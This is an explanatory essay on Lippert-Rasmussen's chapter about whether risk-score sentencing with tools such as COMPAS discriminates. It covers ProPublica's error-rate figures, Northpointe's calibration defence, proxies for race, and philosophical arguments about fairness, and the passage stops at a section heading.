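# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen on Algorithm-Based Sentencing and Discrimination

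## What is the chapter about, and what dispute does it enter?

"Algorithm-Based Sentencing and Discrimination" is a chapter by the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection that Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts edited for Oxford University Press. In many American courts, a computer program estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and the judge may take that estimate into account when passing sentence. Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether sentencing people this way discriminates against some of them.

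The program is a risk-assessment algorithm, which uses facts about an offender to score how likely that person is to reoffend. Because many crimes are never discovered, researchers measure reoffending, or recidivism, by counting new arrests, charges or convictions.

Lippert-Rasmussen is professor of political science at Aarhus University, where he heads a research centre on discrimination. He had written on the subject for years before he turned to sentencing, most fully in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), a book on the nature of discrimination. His editors are Ryberg, a philosopher of law at Roskilde University, and Roberts, a criminologist at Oxford. The publisher describes their collection as the first devoted exclusively to the ethics and penal theory of artificial intelligence at sentencing. The hope is that such systems would save money and make sentences more consistent; one of the fears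 is that they would reproduce historical biases. Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter is the fifth of thirteen. It follows three chapters on transparency and precedes one by Benjamin Davies and Thomas Douglas on a narrower question about race.

The chapter has no open-access edition, so this account relies on two other texts. One is *When algorithms discriminate* (Fossum, 2018), an interview Lippert-Rasmussen gave to his university while the book was in press. Its printed date of August 2018 must be wrong, because Ingrid Fossum opens with the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

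The other text is *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas 2020), a draft of the neighbouring chapter. Three of its notes refer to Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter. Davies and Douglas credit him in one with the point that using a tool can be directly discriminatory for reasons outside the tool, refer the reader to him in another on indirect discrimination, and cite him in a third on the habit of calling the tools themselves discriminatory. He commented on earlier versions of their chapter, so the notes are probably fair to him, but they only point to his chapter without giving arguments.

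He has since returned to the subject in several papers, including *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* and a 2024 article, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. These are evidence of his later views, which may differ from those he held when he wrote the chapter.

### How a score reaches the judge

The dispute centres on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial algorithm from the company Northpointe. It began in 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. According to *Machine Bias*, Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and criminal records supply the other answers. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and how often the defendant got into fights at school. Defendants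 also have to say whether they agree with certain opinions, for example that a hungry person has a right to steal. Education and employment also affect the scores.

None of the questions is about race, but the answers to several correlate with it. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty, joblessness and social marginalisation, and that removing them reduces accuracy. Northpointe keeps its exact calculations secret.

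The result is a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The number ranks an offender against other offenders, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime.

In Wisconsin the corrections department attached the scores to the presentence report, a confidential file that the judge reads before the hearing. Judges were supposed to use them mainly to decide who was suited to probation or treatment, not to lengthen prison terms. But when Paul Zilly was sentenced for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, the scores put him at high risk of future violence. His lawyer had accepted a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. After looking at the scores, Judge James Babler threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and Babler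 cut the term to eighteen months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score. The effect of a score on a sentence is rarely known, but Babler's account puts it at about six months in this case.

It is unclear how typical this is. In the thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, which uses data from the Wisconsin corrections department, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that an offender's COMPAS level may not correspond to sentence length, and concluded that judges deviate from the scores. This matters for discrimination because a score that every judge ignored would leave nobody worse off. Davies and Douglas assume that courts give longer or otherwise harsher sentences to people in the high-risk categories. Lippert-Rasmussen assumes much the same in his later paper, writing that higher scores "generally" lead to longer incarceration. Zilly's case fits the assumption,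 but neither text gives enough support for it as a generalisation about American courts.

If the assumption holds, mistakes can harm both offenders and victims. A false positive is someone the algorithm predicted would reoffend but who does not. That person may spend extra months in prison to prevent a crime that was never going to happen, or may lose a place in a treatment programme that would have kept them out of prison. A false negative is someone the algorithm predicted would not reoffend but who does. This mistake benefits the offender but harms the next victim.

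### ProPublica's numbers

ProPublica wanted to know whether black and white defendants bore these mistakes equally. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who had been assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records running up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, the same period used in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To calculate the error rates, they used the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up and treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

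Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the most famous evidence in the debate about sentencing concerns people awaiting trial. The figures are still relevant because the same product is also used for sentencing and parole. But they describe how the scores sort defendants and don't show what judges then did with convicted offenders.

The counts for black and white defendants were as follows.

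| | Score 1–4: predicted not to reoffend | Score 5–10: predicted to reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Each group has its own two-by-two table, and the error rates come from reading along the rows. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the algorithm had predicted would. It was 44.9% for black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended whom the algorithm had predicted would not. It was 28.0% for black defendants (532 out of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 out of 966). Error-rate parity would require both rates to be the same in both groups, and COMPAS was far from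 meeting that requirement. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly predicted to reoffend, while among those who did, white defendants were much more likely to have been wrongly predicted not to.

COMPAS was still about as good at ranking black defendants by risk as it was at ranking white defendants. ProPublica found that the scores put two people in the right order of risk 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Fossum's article, which describes such algorithms as very accurate. The total amount of error was similar for both groups, but the errors differed in direction.

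The error rates have held up fairly well. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "predicted to reoffend" too low, but when only scores from 8 to 10 counted, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives. The data had a more serious fault. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists misapplied the cut-off date for their sample and so included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. It does change any figure calculated from reoffenders and non-reoffenders together, including those on which Northpointe's defence depends.

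### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe told ProPublica that it did not accept the results. The defence that philosophers have since debated is a different one, and it leaves the error rates standing. As Lippert-Rasmussen tells it in his later paper, Northpointe conceded the facts and answered that the scores were calibrated across groups, and that nothing more was necessary for fairness. Calibration across groups means that a given score goes with the same chance of reoffending whichever group the person belongs to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the condition as

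P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s,

where Y = 1 means that the person reoffends, S is the score, and R is the person's race, black or white.

The table is too coarse to test this score by score, but reading down its columns gives a rough test. Of the 2,174 black defendants who scored 5 or more, 1,369 reoffended, or 63%. Of the 854 white defendants who scored 5 or more, 505 did, or 59%. A judge who saw a score in that range could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion about a black defendant as about a white one. The small gap does not suggest that the scores overstated the risk of black defendants, and neither do the results for low scores. Among defendants who scored 4 or less, 35% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of the white ones.

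Strictly speaking, this rough version is called predictive parity. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe argued for predictive parity, while another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, argued for calibration. A score can satisfy one criterion without the other, because two groups may be spread differently over the scores within the same band. The difference matters little here, because Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated on the Broward data and also satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one.

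Both sides were right about the arithmetic, which they based on the same eight counts. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and compared their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how often they reoffended. Northpointe's method seems natural to a judge, who at sentencing knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. It seems less natural to a defendant who was never going to reoffend and wants to know why, among people like him, black defendants received bad scores twice as often as white defendants.

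The two ways of counting disagree because the groups reoffended at different rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted property. Here it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, though both figures are too high because of the fault in the sample. When base rates differ, an algorithm cannot both be calibrated across groups and have equal error rates, except in special cases.

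Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter enters this dispute, although he mentions neither COMPAS nor error rates in the interview with Fossum. His example is two offenders, one black and one white, who have committed the same crime. The algorithm rates the black offender as more dangerous, and that offender gets a harsher sentence. Lippert-Rasmussen asks, "Is this fair?"

### Where courts use such scores now

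In 2016 ProPublica counted nine states whose judges received risk scores at sentencing: Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Kentucky, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin. *Risk by Code*, an opinion piece the San Marcos Daily Record published online in January 2026, says American courts increasingly rely on such scores for parole and for the length of sentences. It also cites the main legal limit, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that lets judges consider a COMPAS score but not base a sentence on it alone. *Look before we leap into future of AI sentencing*, Ososami's review of the book, notes that pre-sentence reports in England and Wales draw on a tool called the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The European Union's AI Act classes certain systems for courts and law enforcement as high-risk. An amendment delayed the duties for these systems until December 2, 2027, as The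 National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

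## Does sentencing by risk score discriminate, and against whom?

Suppose a judge sentences an offender with the help of a risk score from an algorithm that had no information about race. Whether the judge discriminates depends on what counts as discrimination, and philosophers use the word for several things.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because they belong to a social group, such as a race. Davies and Douglas, whose definition draws on European law, add that race need only be part of the reason. On their account, a court discriminates directly through a risk tool if the tool uses race as a predictor and the court then uses the prediction against the offender. A race-blind score does not meet the first condition, but it may still discriminate directly on another basis, such as age. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide includes age among its twelve variables, so a court that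 followed it would give some people longer sentences partly because of their age.

Indirect discrimination is treatment that is not based on group membership but disadvantages one group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire anyone of below-average height. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. A risk score based on unemployment and previous convictions works in a similar way, because both are more common among black Americans than among white ones. A disproportionate effect is not enough to make a score indirectly discriminatory. Men also get higher scores than women, partly because they reoffend more, and Davies and Douglas see nothing obviously bad in that. For race, they suspect that using these tools is often indirectly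 discriminatory, because it does most harm to groups that are already disadvantaged and may not bring enough benefit to justify that harm.

Statistical discrimination is treating people differently based on statistics about groups they belong to. It can be direct or indirect, and every risk score involves it. As Jorgensen explains in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, if an offender has feature G, and a proportion x of the people in the database with G were arrested again, the algorithm gives the offender a risk of about x. All the evidence for that figure comes from other people's behaviour. The algorithm's inputs define the groups, for instance unemployed men in their twenties with two convictions.

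Lippert-Rasmussen did not treat this as wrong in itself when he spoke to Fossum in 2020. He thought it was probably fine for the police to put more effort into preventing violence among young men than among elderly women. He was more troubled by employers who prefer men because women, on average, take longer parental leave.

Individual victims are harder to identify when the discrimination is indirect. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Discrimination*, Sangiuliano imagines an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. A tall woman keeps her job and a short man loses his, and it is unclear whether the rule discriminates indirectly against either of them. Sentencing by risk score raises the same question about a black offender with a steady job and a short record, who gets a low score, and a white offender with no job and a long record, who gets a high one. The white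 offender may have a good complaint about the score, but it is hard to see how that complaint could be about race.

### The court and the tool

A court can still discriminate directly when its algorithm leaves out race. Davies and Douglas illustrate Lippert-Rasmussen's point about reasons outside the tool with a policymaker who adopts a tool partly because she is indifferent to the harm it will do to a particular racial group. Race has affected her decision to use the algorithm, even though the algorithm has no data on anyone's race.

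In the interview, Lippert-Rasmussen seems to go further. Fossum reports him as saying that discrimination against black people in American criminal justice is unintentional and therefore indirect, but that it might be direct discrimination if people know the algorithms have unfair consequences for black defendants and support them anyway. The wording is Fossum's, and "might" makes the claim tentative. Taken literally, though, the remark ties direct discrimination to foresight, whereas Davies and Douglas tie it to indifference.

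Suppose two legislators have read ProPublica's figures and vote for the tool, foreseeing the harm to black defendants. One does so because she does not much care what happens to them, and she would have voted against it if the same burden had fallen on white defendants. The other dislikes the figures but believes judges would do worse without the tool, and would have voted the same way whichever group was harmed. Direct discrimination requires treating people worse than one would have treated others, and only the first legislator does this.

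The literal reading would also make indirect discrimination very hard to justify. A legislature can justify a disproportionate effect only by weighing it against the benefits, which requires knowing about the effect. If that knowledge were enough to make discrimination direct, any attempt to justify such a policy would make it directly discriminatory. It seems better to treat foresight as evidence of indifference. An official who has known about the effect for years and never looked for a less harmful tool probably does not care very much.

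Even carelessness may not make the discrimination direct. Sangiuliano reports that the philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks indirect discrimination is a kind of negligence, a failure to give other people's interests equal weight. Thomsen distinguishes the choice of a policy from the policy itself. He imagines a misogynist who tries to keep women out by preferring applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies, but whose ideas about women are so outdated that the policy does not disadvantage them. His choice is directly discriminatory even though the policy is not discriminatory at all. By the same reasoning, an indifferent policymaker can discriminate directly by choosing a tool that is at most indirectly discriminatory.

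Davies and Douglas sometimes speak as if a tool can be discriminatory, but they explain that this is shorthand. They do not think algorithms are agents or can act wrongly. They use "discriminatory tool" to mean one whose use in sentencing would be discriminatory because of features of the tool, rather than the circumstances in which a particular court uses it. Their reference to Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter does not show whether he accepts the shorthand.

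Thomsen raises a more basic doubt about whether a prediction by itself disadvantages anyone. He imagines an algorithm that diagnoses a dangerous disease and uses sex and ethnicity because they make the diagnosis more accurate. If doctors treat everyone who tests positive, all groups gain. In a second case, a racist and sexist government kills the women and members of ethnic minorities who test positive. The killings are horrific discrimination, but the algorithm gives the same diagnoses as before. Thomsen concludes that in both cases the algorithm discriminates between groups, since it treats them differently, but arguably does not discriminate against any of them.

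The same goes for risk scores, which a court could use to decide who gets extra help, roughly as Wisconsin officially intended. Thomsen shifts the blame from the algorithm to the court without reducing it. Where groups differ in their risk of reoffending, he writes, using predicted risk to justify longer imprisonment indirectly discriminates against the higher-risk groups, whether or not the algorithm takes ethnicity as an input. Here he cites "Lippert-Rasmussen 2021", which is missing from his bibliography and is probably the chapter under an earlier date.

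### Proxies for race

A proxy is a permitted variable, or combination of variables, that carries information about a group membership left out of the data. The answers to several COMPAS questions are proxies for race, so an algorithm can depend heavily on race without receiving it as an input.

Thomsen shows this with two imaginary algorithms whose inputs all run from 0 to 1. The first gives sex a weight of 2 and some other feature a weight of 100, so sex rarely changes the result. The second ignores sex but gives a weight of 5,000 to a feature on which women tend to have higher values than men, so sex almost determines the result. The second algorithm therefore discriminates much more strongly than the first, even though its discrimination is indirect and the first's is direct. Thomsen concedes that this would not happen with two algorithms that predicted the same outcome as accurately as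 possible, because a proxy for sex would then get no more weight than sex itself.

Older tools contain proxies that capture race imperfectly. Davies and Douglas are worried about machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in a large body of past cases. With enough data it might learn what they call a perfect proxy, a combination of variables that captures the whole correlation between race and measured reoffending. Adding race to the inputs would then change nobody's risk category. If X stands for all the inputs together, Y = 1 for reoffending and R for race, the idea is roughly that

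P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = w) for every x.

Davies and Douglas leave open whether using such a proxy would literally be direct discrimination. It would not be if direct discrimination requires the concept of race to play a part in the decision, but it might be if race itself need only cause the characteristics that make up the proxy. They ask whether using a perfect proxy would be as wrong as using race openly.

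Their answer is hard to dispute on who gets which sentence. An algorithm with a perfect proxy for race puts each person in the same category as an algorithm that also uses race, so any objection to those sentences applies equally to both. Objections about how people feel may not apply equally. For example, an offender who does not know that the tool tracks race is less likely to feel humiliated by it.

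The more original part is about what using the tool would express. Davies and Douglas imagine two isolated towns, Springfield and Shelbyville. The people of Springfield hate the people of Shelbyville simply for living there. Nobody from either town has visited the other, so nobody knows that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is black. Then Bart, a Springfielder, visits Shelbyville, discovers the racial divide, and learns that racism and poverty drove Springfield's black residents out generations ago. The news spreads through Springfield, and the hatred continues. Before Bart's trip, saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" was nasty but probably did not express racial disrespect. Once the news has spread, it does, even when the speaker is one of the few who have not heard it.

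Davies and Douglas think a perfect proxy would plausibly acquire the same kind of meaning once people knew about it, at least if nobody tried to reduce its effects and members of an oppressed group reasonably saw its use as indifference to past injustice. Using it could then be as disrespectful as using race openly. They are less sure about weak proxies. If Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% black, the Springfielders' hostility would not so clearly be racist.

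The analogy has two problems. First, the Springfielders start with hatred and a court starts with a forecast, so Davies and Douglas have to rely on the perceived indifference of the tool's users to connect the two cases. Second, "from Shelbyville" picks out all and only the black people of the region, which is much more than their definition of a perfect proxy requires. If poverty explained the whole difference in reoffending between black and white offenders, it would be a perfect proxy by their definition, even though many poor offenders are white and the algorithm would treat them exactly like poor black offenders. Using race openly would not improve the forecast, because poverty would already account for the whole difference. That algorithm may be unjust to the poor, but it is much less like the Shelbyville case.

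An algorithm that met the condition above and reported the risks correctly would be calibrated across groups, the property COMPAS's defenders appealed to. So the argument from Shelbyville needs a proxy that identifies people's race, not just one that makes knowing their race redundant. Davies and Douglas give no example of a court using a tool with either kind of proxy.

### A third kind of discrimination

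In 2020 Lippert-Rasmussen described the problem to Fossum as a choice between direct and indirect discrimination. In 2025, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, he and Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University argued for a third class, which they call "non-direct" discrimination. According to the abstract from Aarhus University, this class includes important types of algorithmic discrimination and is also meant to cover some cases of implicit bias.

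Sangiuliano illustrates this reasoning with a perfect proxy of the Shelbyville kind. In his example, every woman is under 5 feet 10 inches, every man is taller, and an employer fires everyone below that height. The rule does not represent anyone as a woman, so it does not look like direct discrimination. But it affects all women and no men, exactly as an openly sexist rule would, so it does not look like ordinary indirect discrimination either. Thomsen would disagree, because he thinks an algorithm discriminates directly if it uses sex and indirectly if it uses only proxies.

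Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters in law. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that European law generally allows an objective justification for indirect discrimination but not for direct discrimination. If there is a third class, it is unclear which rule should apply to it.

COMPAS would probably not belong in that class if the class requires a proxy as exact as height in Sangiuliano's example. In the Broward County data, 41% of black defendants had low scores and 35% of white defendants had medium or high ones, so a medium or high score is far from an exact proxy for being black. On that reading, the 2025 paper does not change the case against COMPAS, which is still that it discriminates indirectly.

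### What would make it wrong?

A familiar complaint is that sentencing by risk score fails to treat the offender as an individual. Lippert-Rasmussen made this complaint himself in 2020, when he told Fossum that someone who is not dangerous may be unlucky enough to fall into a group that the algorithm classifies as dangerous, and is then "treated as a statistical number rather than as an individual". He also said that statistical discrimination may undermine a right to be treated as an individual.

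This is a little surprising, because in 2011 he had criticised a common understanding of that right. As Jorgensen reports, he pointed out that more personalised treatment can leave people worse off, and that it conflicts with other principles of justice, such as applying general laws equally to everyone. If the complaint is only that scores are too crude, more data would resolve it. Davies and Douglas accept this when they say the objection is weaker against machine learning, which can draw finer distinctions than older tools. His 2020 remarks are consistent with his 2011 criticism only if the right protects something other than personalisation, and he does not say in the interview what that is.

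Jorgensen instead thinks the right protects a fair distribution of the law's burdens and benefits, so one person's wrongdoing cannot justify placing extra burdens on someone else who resembles them. In her view, a court may use a predictor only if people can control it and can know that the court uses it, and if those who bear its unavoidable extra burdens get benefits that outweigh them.

COMPAS does badly on this test because nobody chooses whether their parents go to prison, and Northpointe keeps its calculations secret. A tool could limit itself to things people can control, such as their own criminal record, but Davies and Douglas know of no widely used tool that does so. The requirement about burdens also rules out a defence that Lippert-Rasmussen mentions in the interview. He says that much American crime takes place within racial groups, so long sentences for black offenders might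 benefit other black people. Jorgensen's view is that safer neighbours cannot compensate an offender for extra months in prison. The benefit is also uncertain, since Fossum reports Lippert-Rasmussen as saying that punishment may increase crime.

Her account is demanding, since it would stop even a judge who uses no algorithm from relying on an offender's bad neighbourhood. Some readers will take that as a reason to doubt it. But it explains why offenders might object even to an accurate score, which the demand for more personal treatment does not.

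Lippert-Rasmussen's other complaint in 2020 was about equal status. He said that algorithms are associated with stigma and inferiority, and that African Americans already see themselves as profiled by the police and as second-rate citizens. He expected the algorithms to reduce crime in the short term but to damage relations between black and white people in the long term. The interview gives no evidence for these empirical predictions. They also depend on people knowing about the scores, since a score is unlikely to make people feel like second-rate citizens if they have never heard of it.

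The charge he has examined most closely is that risk scores compound injustice, an idea Sangiuliano attributes to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. If discrimination kept a man out of work, and his unemployment raises his risk score and so lengthens his sentence, the court has used the effect of one injustice to make him worse off again. This can happen even when the data are accurate. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, distinguishes between misleading correlations, such as those that arise when police patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily and so record more crime there, and accurate ones that may themselves result from discrimination. Better data would help only with the misleading correlations.

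Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that compounding injustice is often wrong but rejects Hellman's explanation. His 2022 article, which Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* summarises, distinguishes two duties. The anti-compounding duty forbids disadvantaging people on the basis of information that reflects earlier injustice against them. *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen 2023) describes the proportionality duty as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that some of the first duty's appeal comes from the second. When COMPAS wrongs black Americans by compounding injustice, the wrong is either disrespect or the disproportionate burden.

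A court might lengthen sentences because of a feature that is most common in a group that has suffered a great deal of injustice. If the feature has nothing to do with past injustice, the court would not be compounding injustice in Hellman's sense, but it would still be adding to the burdens of people who already have more than their share. If that seems just as bad as lengthening sentences because of unemployment that discrimination caused, then Lippert-Rasmussen is probably right that the size of the burden matters more than where the information came from. Hellman's defenders can reply that a court that uses the results of an injustice becomes implicated in it, whatever the size of the burden.

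If Hellman is right, courts have a reason to remove inputs such as unemployment from the score whenever those inputs reflect past discrimination. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, removing them helps only if it reduces the extra time that black offenders spend in prison, and a court could get the same reduction by keeping the inputs and giving the score less weight.

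## Do unequal reoffending rates make the scores unfair?

Because reoffending rates differed between groups in Broward County, an imperfect algorithm like COMPAS had to fail either ProPublica's test or Northpointe's. Lippert-Rasmussen discusses which failure is unfair in two later papers, a chapter for a Lund University volume and the 2024 article. Both rely on a hiring example that also shows why the tests conflict.

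### Why the two tests conflict

Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that are correct. Chouldechova showed that in every group

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

This follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the algorithm correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that number by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

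If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1−p) can differ on the right-hand side of the equation, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The exception is an algorithm that never wrongly flags anyone, since PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

In Lippert-Rasmussen's Job Market example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex and correctly assesses 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

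| | Judged qualified | Judged unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, qualified | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Men, unqualified | 32 | 288 | 320 |
| Women, qualified | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, unqualified | 48 | 432 | 480 |

Both error rates are 10% for both sexes. But a verdict of "qualified" is correct for 162 of 194 men (84%) and only 18 of 66 women (27%). The identity gives the same false positive rate from very different ingredients:

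- Men: (180/320) × (32/162) × 0.9 = 0.10
- Women: (20/480) × (48/18) × 0.9 = 0.10

To make its approvals of women as reliable as its approvals of men, while still recognising 90% of the qualified women, the committee would have to cut the women's false positive rate to (20/480) × (32/162) × 0.9, or about 0.7%. It would then wrongly approve three or four women instead of 48. Approving more men would not equalise the figures, because even if the committee approved all 500 men, 36% of them would be qualified, compared with 27% of the women it currently approves.

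Greater accuracy makes the conflict milder. If the committee were right 99% of the time, its positive verdicts would be correct for 98% of men and 80% of women, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 56. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a general version of this. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they show that a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the imbalance in errors equals

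(mean squared error of the score) × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)],

where G = 1 marks membership of one of the two groups and Y = 1 means that the predicted outcome occurs. They call this product the "total unfairness budget". In Job Market the error rates are equal, so the whole budget goes on miscalibration. When they tried out standard methods for making algorithms fairer on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of disparity tended to increase another, and the loss of accuracy made the total larger. The name is a little misleading, because disparities in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, and two wrongs to different people do not.

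Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS were changed to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping a high score as reliable as it was, it would miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the reliability of a high score differ somewhat between the groups, since even a small difference allows much more balanced error rates.

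She also showed how unequal error rates lead to unequal prison time. If everyone with a high score gets the same extra term, the average gap in extra prison time between black and white people who would not reoffend is that term multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, an extra year for high scores would add about two and a half months more to the average sentence of black non-reoffenders than to that of white ones.

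### Three claims that cannot all be true

Researchers often test employers for bias by sending them applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a man or a woman. A study of this kind, called an audit study, would clear the committee in Job Market, because changing an applicant's sex never changes the verdict. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is not biased against men, even though its verdicts are badly miscalibrated. This leads him to three claims that each look plausible:

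1. Miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Miscalibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

These three claims cannot all be true. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the claim about hiring and defends the comparison with sentencing by rejecting the obvious ways of distinguishing the two. He therefore rejects the claim about sentencing, which is Northpointe's position.

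One could instead say that the committee is unfair to men. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that this view has absurd consequences. Suppose the committee starts giving men extra points for being men, and so approves 95% of qualified men and 20% of unqualified ones. Even then, 73% of approved men would be qualified, compared with 27% of approved women. If miscalibration were unfair bias, men could still complain of it even though the committee favors them for their sex.

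It is also hard to find a man with a good complaint. The men who would gain from calibration are among the 306 whom the committee turned down, and 288 of those are unqualified. An unqualified man is already as likely to be chosen by mistake as an unqualified woman. Giving him a better chance would make it harder for qualified women to get the job. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that these points are not conclusive, but they seem strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the committee should favour men.

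### Long's argument and its mirror image

Lippert-Rasmussen rejects Northpointe's position with an argument that the philosopher Robert Long had used to defend calibration. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) imagines a teacher marking essays from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B; in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher uses the same standards for everyone, and 80% of the Bs are correct in each section: 2 of the 10 Bs in section 1 are wrong, as are 4 of the 20 in section 2. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

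Filbert, who is in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, since the teacher would have marked his essay in the same way in section 1. He generalises the point as follows:

1. A higher false positive rate does not give a group's members any reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
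2. If inequality in some measure gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of that inequality.
3. If nobody can complain of this, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.
4. So unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

The same goes for a black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rated as high risk. If his race had been different and nothing else about him had changed, he would have given the same answers and received the same score.

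Lippert-Rasmussen finds this argument forceful, but points out that it works equally well against calibration. An unqualified man in Job Market might complain that a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men are unqualified, and that he was therefore denied a fair chance of being approved by mistake. But his chance would still have been 10% if he had been an unqualified woman. He has no reason to wish he were a woman, so by Long's own reasoning, miscalibration that comes from unequal base rates is not enough to make a procedure unfair either.

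Lippert-Rasmussen therefore suggests replacing Northpointe's position with the weaker claim that miscalibration in sentencing is unfair discrimination unless it reflects different base rates. This is consistent with his claims about hiring and about the comparison. Miscalibration can still be a warning sign. If men from a minority stereotyped as dangerous reoffended less often than other men with the same score, and base rates did not explain it, the likely explanation would be bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, use Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition of discrimination to argue, similarly, that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others.

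Both arguments depend on changing a person's group and nothing else. Jenny Magnusson, who commented on Lippert-Rasmussen's paper at Lund, objected that if a black American defendant had been white, he would probably also have had a better education, a better job and a home in an area with less crime, and so a lower score. Lippert-Rasmussen answers on Long's behalf that these differences matter to social justice, but that the argument is only about whether the procedure is fair.

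That answer protects the argument but makes its conclusion quite modest. Any procedure that ignores group membership will treat a person the same way if only their group changes. Every race-blind score would therefore pass the test, including one based on a poor, uncorrected proxy for race.

Long's example does not address one argument for equal error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher David Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, even when they will behave well. A man from a poor neighbourhood who will never reoffend has trouble showing this, because the available evidence makes him look like people who will. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Filbert does not have this problem, because being in section 2 did not make his essay look worse.

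### The case for calibration

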